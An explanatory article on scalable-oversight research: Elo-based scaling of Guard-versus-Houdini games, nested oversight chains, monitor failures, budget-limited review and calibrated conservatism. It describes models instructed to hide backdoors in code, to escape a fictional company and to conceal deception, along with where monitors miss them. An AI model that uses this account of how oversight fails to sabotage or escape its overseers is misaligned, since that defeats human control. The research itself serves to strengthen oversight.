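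## How oversight success falls as the capability gap grows

An overseer may catch most of what a slightly stronger AI system does wrong but almost nothing of what a much stronger one does wrong. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly oversight success falls as the gap grows. They had 14 language models play four games in which one player, called Houdini, tries to get away with something and the other, the Guard, tries to stop it.

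### Two ratings for each model

Guard and Houdini have Elo ratings, as chess players do. The Elo formula gives a Guard rated 400 points below Houdini a $1/(1+10^{400/400}) = 1/11$, or about 9%, chance of winning. A Guard rated 200 points below has a 24% chance.

In each game, a model gets one rating as the Guard and another as Houdini. For its general ability, Engels and colleagues use its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. They then assume a simple link between general ability $g$ and the rating $E$ in a particular game:

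$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha(g-g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$ a model is too weak to play the game, so a little more general ability doesn't raise its rating. Above $g_2$ it already plays as well as anyone can, like most adults at noughts and crosses. In between, each extra point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points to the rating. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 for the Guard and 2 for Houdini, making both models 100 points more capable in this range raises the Guard's rating by 50 and Houdini's by 200, which puts the Guard another 150 points behind.

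Engels and colleagues checked this on a version of the game Nim. Two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win by answering each move with whatever number brings the two moves to a total of 5. Each language model wrote a program to play the game. Ratings at the game were flat among the weakest models, then rose with general ability, as measured by votes on Chatbot Arena, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy. Some weaker models didn't fit the pattern, possibly because the votes also reflect which answers people like.

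### Debate, Mafia, hidden flaws and escapes

The table shows how often Engels and colleagues expect oversight to succeed when the system is 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability and intermediate overseers are used in the best possible way.

| Game | The Guard's task | What more general ability adds | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Better judges, but hardly better debaters | 51.7% |
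| Mafia | As five villagers, work out which player is secretly the killer | Better play on both sides, especially the villagers' | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that Houdini has hidden in a program | Much better saboteurs and slightly better reviewers | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Better monitors, but hardly better escapers | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. The other games have much lower success rates, but a player who acts at random almost never wins them.

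The games also differ in how much each side gains from ability and in which side starts ahead. In Wargames, general ability helps the Guard much more than Houdini, which favors the overseer. But Wargames still has the lowest oversight success rate of the four games, so the Guard must start far behind.

In Backdoor Code, Houdini starts behind but improves quickly. To win, it must write a flaw that passes the program's normal tests, gives a wrong answer on an input it chose, and escapes the Guard's notice. More capable models met the first two conditions more often, but once they had a working flaw, they were no better at hiding it than weaker models were. Producing working flaws more often can't keep raising Houdini's rating once nearly every attempt produces one, so the extrapolation to much stronger models may be too pessimistic.

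### Chains of overseers

A developer may be able to cross a large capability gap in several smaller steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly more capable one, and if that succeeds, the second model becomes the trusted overseer of a third. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

If one large step succeeds 36% of the time, replacing it with two smaller steps helps only when each succeeds more than 60% of the time, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The next table compares two invented games, both with a total gap of 400 points and $\alpha = 1$ for each player. In the even game, a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability have equal ratings. In the other game, the Guard is rated 400 points above a Houdini of equal general ability.

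| Steps | Even game: each step | Even game: whole chain | Guard ahead: each step | Guard ahead: whole chain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 24% | 6% | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 36% | 2% | 85% | 52% |
| 8 | 43% | 0.1% | 88% | 37% |

In the even game, extra steps only lower the chance that oversight succeeds. When the Guard is ahead, two steps are better than one, but with eight steps the accumulated risk of failure outweighs the benefit of smaller capability gaps.

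For the general case, Engels and colleagues calculate the chain's success for every number of steps from 1 to 20 and pick the best. For games with $\alpha = 1$ on both sides, they also derive a condition. Let $\Delta$ be the total gap in general ability, $n$ the number of steps, and $p$ the chance of success at each step, which depends on $n$. Their condition is equivalent to

$$\frac{\Delta}{n} = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{\ln(1/p)}{1-p}$$

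If the Guard is almost certain to win at each step, the right side is about 174, so the best steps are about 174 points each and a gap of 1,500 points takes about nine. If the Guard is less dominant, the best steps are larger, such as the 200 points in the example. If the Guard has no advantage over an equally capable Houdini, no number of steps satisfies the condition, and a single step is best.

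A chain can't help much in Debate or Wargames. Houdini's rating there hardly depends on general ability, so the first system in the chain is almost as hard to oversee as the last. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps. At larger gaps, a single step is best again, because Houdini has overtaken the Guard.

Even a chain that usually works may not be good enough. For all three steps to succeed 99% of the time, each must succeed about 99.7% of the time, which requires a lead of about 990 points at every step. Engels and colleagues point out that the US goal for nuclear reactors is less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. Developers might also have to repeat the process with every new generation of systems. If each repetition carried a 1% risk of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control would fall to about half after 69 repetitions.

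### Extrapolating from fourteen models

The models' Chatbot Arena ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so the success rates at a gap of 400 are extrapolations. They assume that no rating levels off outside that range. Engels and colleagues ran most of the games between February and April 2025, with models far weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

Nobody appears to have repeated the measurements on newer models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026) still cites the 2025 study for the claim that oversight becomes less successful as the gap grows. Newer work on debates with weak judges doesn't settle the question either. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports mixed results for AI judges, but some of its debaters were only slightly more capable than the judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026)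 reaches a more positive conclusion.

An overseer can also fail for reasons that a single score for general ability doesn't capture. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) gave nine models transcripts in which an assistant tells a customer something supposedly from his file, and asked whether the information had leaked from someone else's. In the easiest cases, the assistant gave the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type instead of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught all of these leaks with no false alarms. The models' average accuracy was 60.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. More capable models did not appear to do better, though nine models is a small sample. Telling the models what to check raised their accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

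When the leaked information looked normal, no model, however capable, could detect the leak from a single transcript. Xu then changed other customers' data, ran the same request again, and gave the models both transcripts and a rule for comparing them. Their accuracy rose to 90%. It stayed at 50% when Xu instead asked them to imagine the second run.

An overseer's success also depends on how it organises its work. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, had AI judges grade attempts to replicate research papers against long lists of criteria. They measured how well the grades matched experts' using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.75 when it judged the criteria in small groups, while the more capable Opus 4.6 scored 0.68 when it judged them all at once. Someone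 comparing only the models' general ability would have expected Opus to score higher. Ability still helped, since the reported differences imply that Opus would have scored about 0.79 by working in groups.

Another assumption is that the steps in a chain fail independently. Two steps that each succeed 76% of the time would then both succeed 58% of the time. If one trick fooled both overseers in the same cases, the chain would succeed 76% of the time, so shared blind spots can make the 58% estimate too low. The more worrying possibility is that the estimate is too high, because a model could pass the first step with a minor flaw that makes it a worse overseer in the second. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence could make errors better or worse, but they tested only single steps.

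The games also differ considerably from real oversight. Houdini misbehaves because it is instructed to, and the hidden flaws are often obvious to people. In Wargames, another language model narrates the story and decides at the end whether the AI has escaped. In 12% of the games, the narrator introduced the same scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, who seems to be a character from a chatbot website. It isn't clear how much such a story reveals about whether a real model could escape from a real company.

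An overseer that detects deception must also act on it. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) had one model try to sell a used car to another, with instructions to hide a transmission fault. A monitor with 2 billion parameters read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer when it detected deception. In some conditions the seller had 235 billion parameters. Buyers walked away more often with the monitor's help, but less capable buyers often accepted a bad deal even after a warning. The researchers checked a sample of the warnings by hand but didn't check cases without a warning, so they can't tell how much deception the monitor missed.

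### Oversight on a budget

An overseer can fail even without a large gap in ability, because checking takes too much time. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 changes to a company's software in a month, and an engineer can properly judge any one of them in two hours. Checking them all would take 20,000 hours, but the engineers have only 1,000. They could spend six minutes on each change, or have an inexpensive model pick out the 500 most suspicious and spend two hours on each. If the model's selection includes 80% of the harmful changes, the engineers can catch at most 80%.

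A tool that halved the time needed for a proper review would let reviewers check twice as many changes, even if they could already assess each one without it. Oversight research can therefore be useful well before systems become too capable for people to understand. It can aim for better judgements with the same resources, or equally good judgements with fewer. Delay matters too, because an AI agent may have to wait for each review before it can continue.

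Akinwande and colleagues found that grading 32 criteria at a time gave a kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for one at a time, and the judge read only about a twenty-third as much text. Dividing the work doesn't always help. When a model could check each item by reading it directly, it handled 64 software patches at once, and splitting them up made no difference or gave slightly worse results.

A company may also choose to provide less oversight than it could. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) therefore distinguishes between how much oversight AI research needs, how much an organisation can provide, and how much it does provide. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods such as debate in production. They also know of no research on how people could keep up with large volumes of AI output, the problem the engineers in the example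 have.

### Calibrated conservatism

Another approach is to make a system more cautious whenever it does harm. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, from May 2026, Overman and Bayati have a strong agent propose several actions, including a safe default $a_0$ such as doing nothing. Weaker overseers score each action, and an action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and the default's:

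$$P(a) = \sum_i |q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)|$$

Here $q_i(a)$ is the score from overseer $i$. The system takes the action with the highest value of $U(a) - \lambda P(a)$, where $U(a)$ is how useful the agent considers the action and $\lambda$ is the level of caution. Suppose a thorough software patch has a usefulness of 0.9 and a penalty of 1.4, and the default has a usefulness of 0.2. The system will choose the default once $\lambda$ reaches 0.5. (An action that the overseers consider safer than the default gets a penalty too, because only the size of the difference counts.)

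After each action, somebody checks whether it did harm, and $\lambda$ changes by $\eta(\ell - \alpha)$. The value of $\ell$ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if not, $\alpha$ is now the rate of harm the developer will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\eta = 0.3$, a harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions cancel out one harmful one. If more than one action in 20 does harm, the system grows more cautious until it falls back on the default.

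Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm over the first $T$ actions is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the initial level of caution and $\bar\lambda$ is a level at which the system always chooses the default. If these are 0 and 3, the limit is 8.7% after 300 actions and 5.1% after 11,000. It holds even if an adversary chooses the situations that the system faces.

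The proof assumes that the default action never does harm, that every other action has a penalty above zero, and that somebody finds out whether each action was harmful. Short delays and random errors in this feedback weaken the guarantee only slightly. The proof does not require competent overseers. The limit on harm would hold even if they gave random scores, though the system would probably get little useful work done. The protection comes from the feedback, so an overseer who can't recognise harm even afterwards can't rely on this method.

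In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, on average, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, and each saw the patch and four random files from the project. The default was the patch Sonnet had spent the least effort on.

| Rule for choosing a patch | Sabotaged patches accepted | Problems solved |
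|---|---:|---:|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Calibrated, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

Sabotage rates stayed near or below their targets, but the overseers contributed little. Choosing the most thorough patch for a random 9% of problems, and the default for the rest, would also have let through about 5% sabotaged patches and solved about 13.5% of the problems. The calibrated method solved 14.3%, which is only two or three more problems out of 300.

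However, a fixed random rule couldn't adapt to change. In another test, the chance of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. With a 5% target, the calibrated method accepted sabotaged patches 6.1% of the time during that period. A majority vote among the overseers, with a threshold that also adjusted to past results, accepted them 18.2% of the time.

The method looked more useful in a text adventure game where players can gain rewards by behaving unethically. With a 15% target, it reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. The player was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the overseers were copies of Haiku 4.5. But separate calls to Sonnet identified the violations, so the feedback came from a model as capable as the player.

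Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes. It becomes more cautious only after harm has happened, which may be acceptable when the harm is a faulty patch that a developer can undo, but not when an AI system has escaped.
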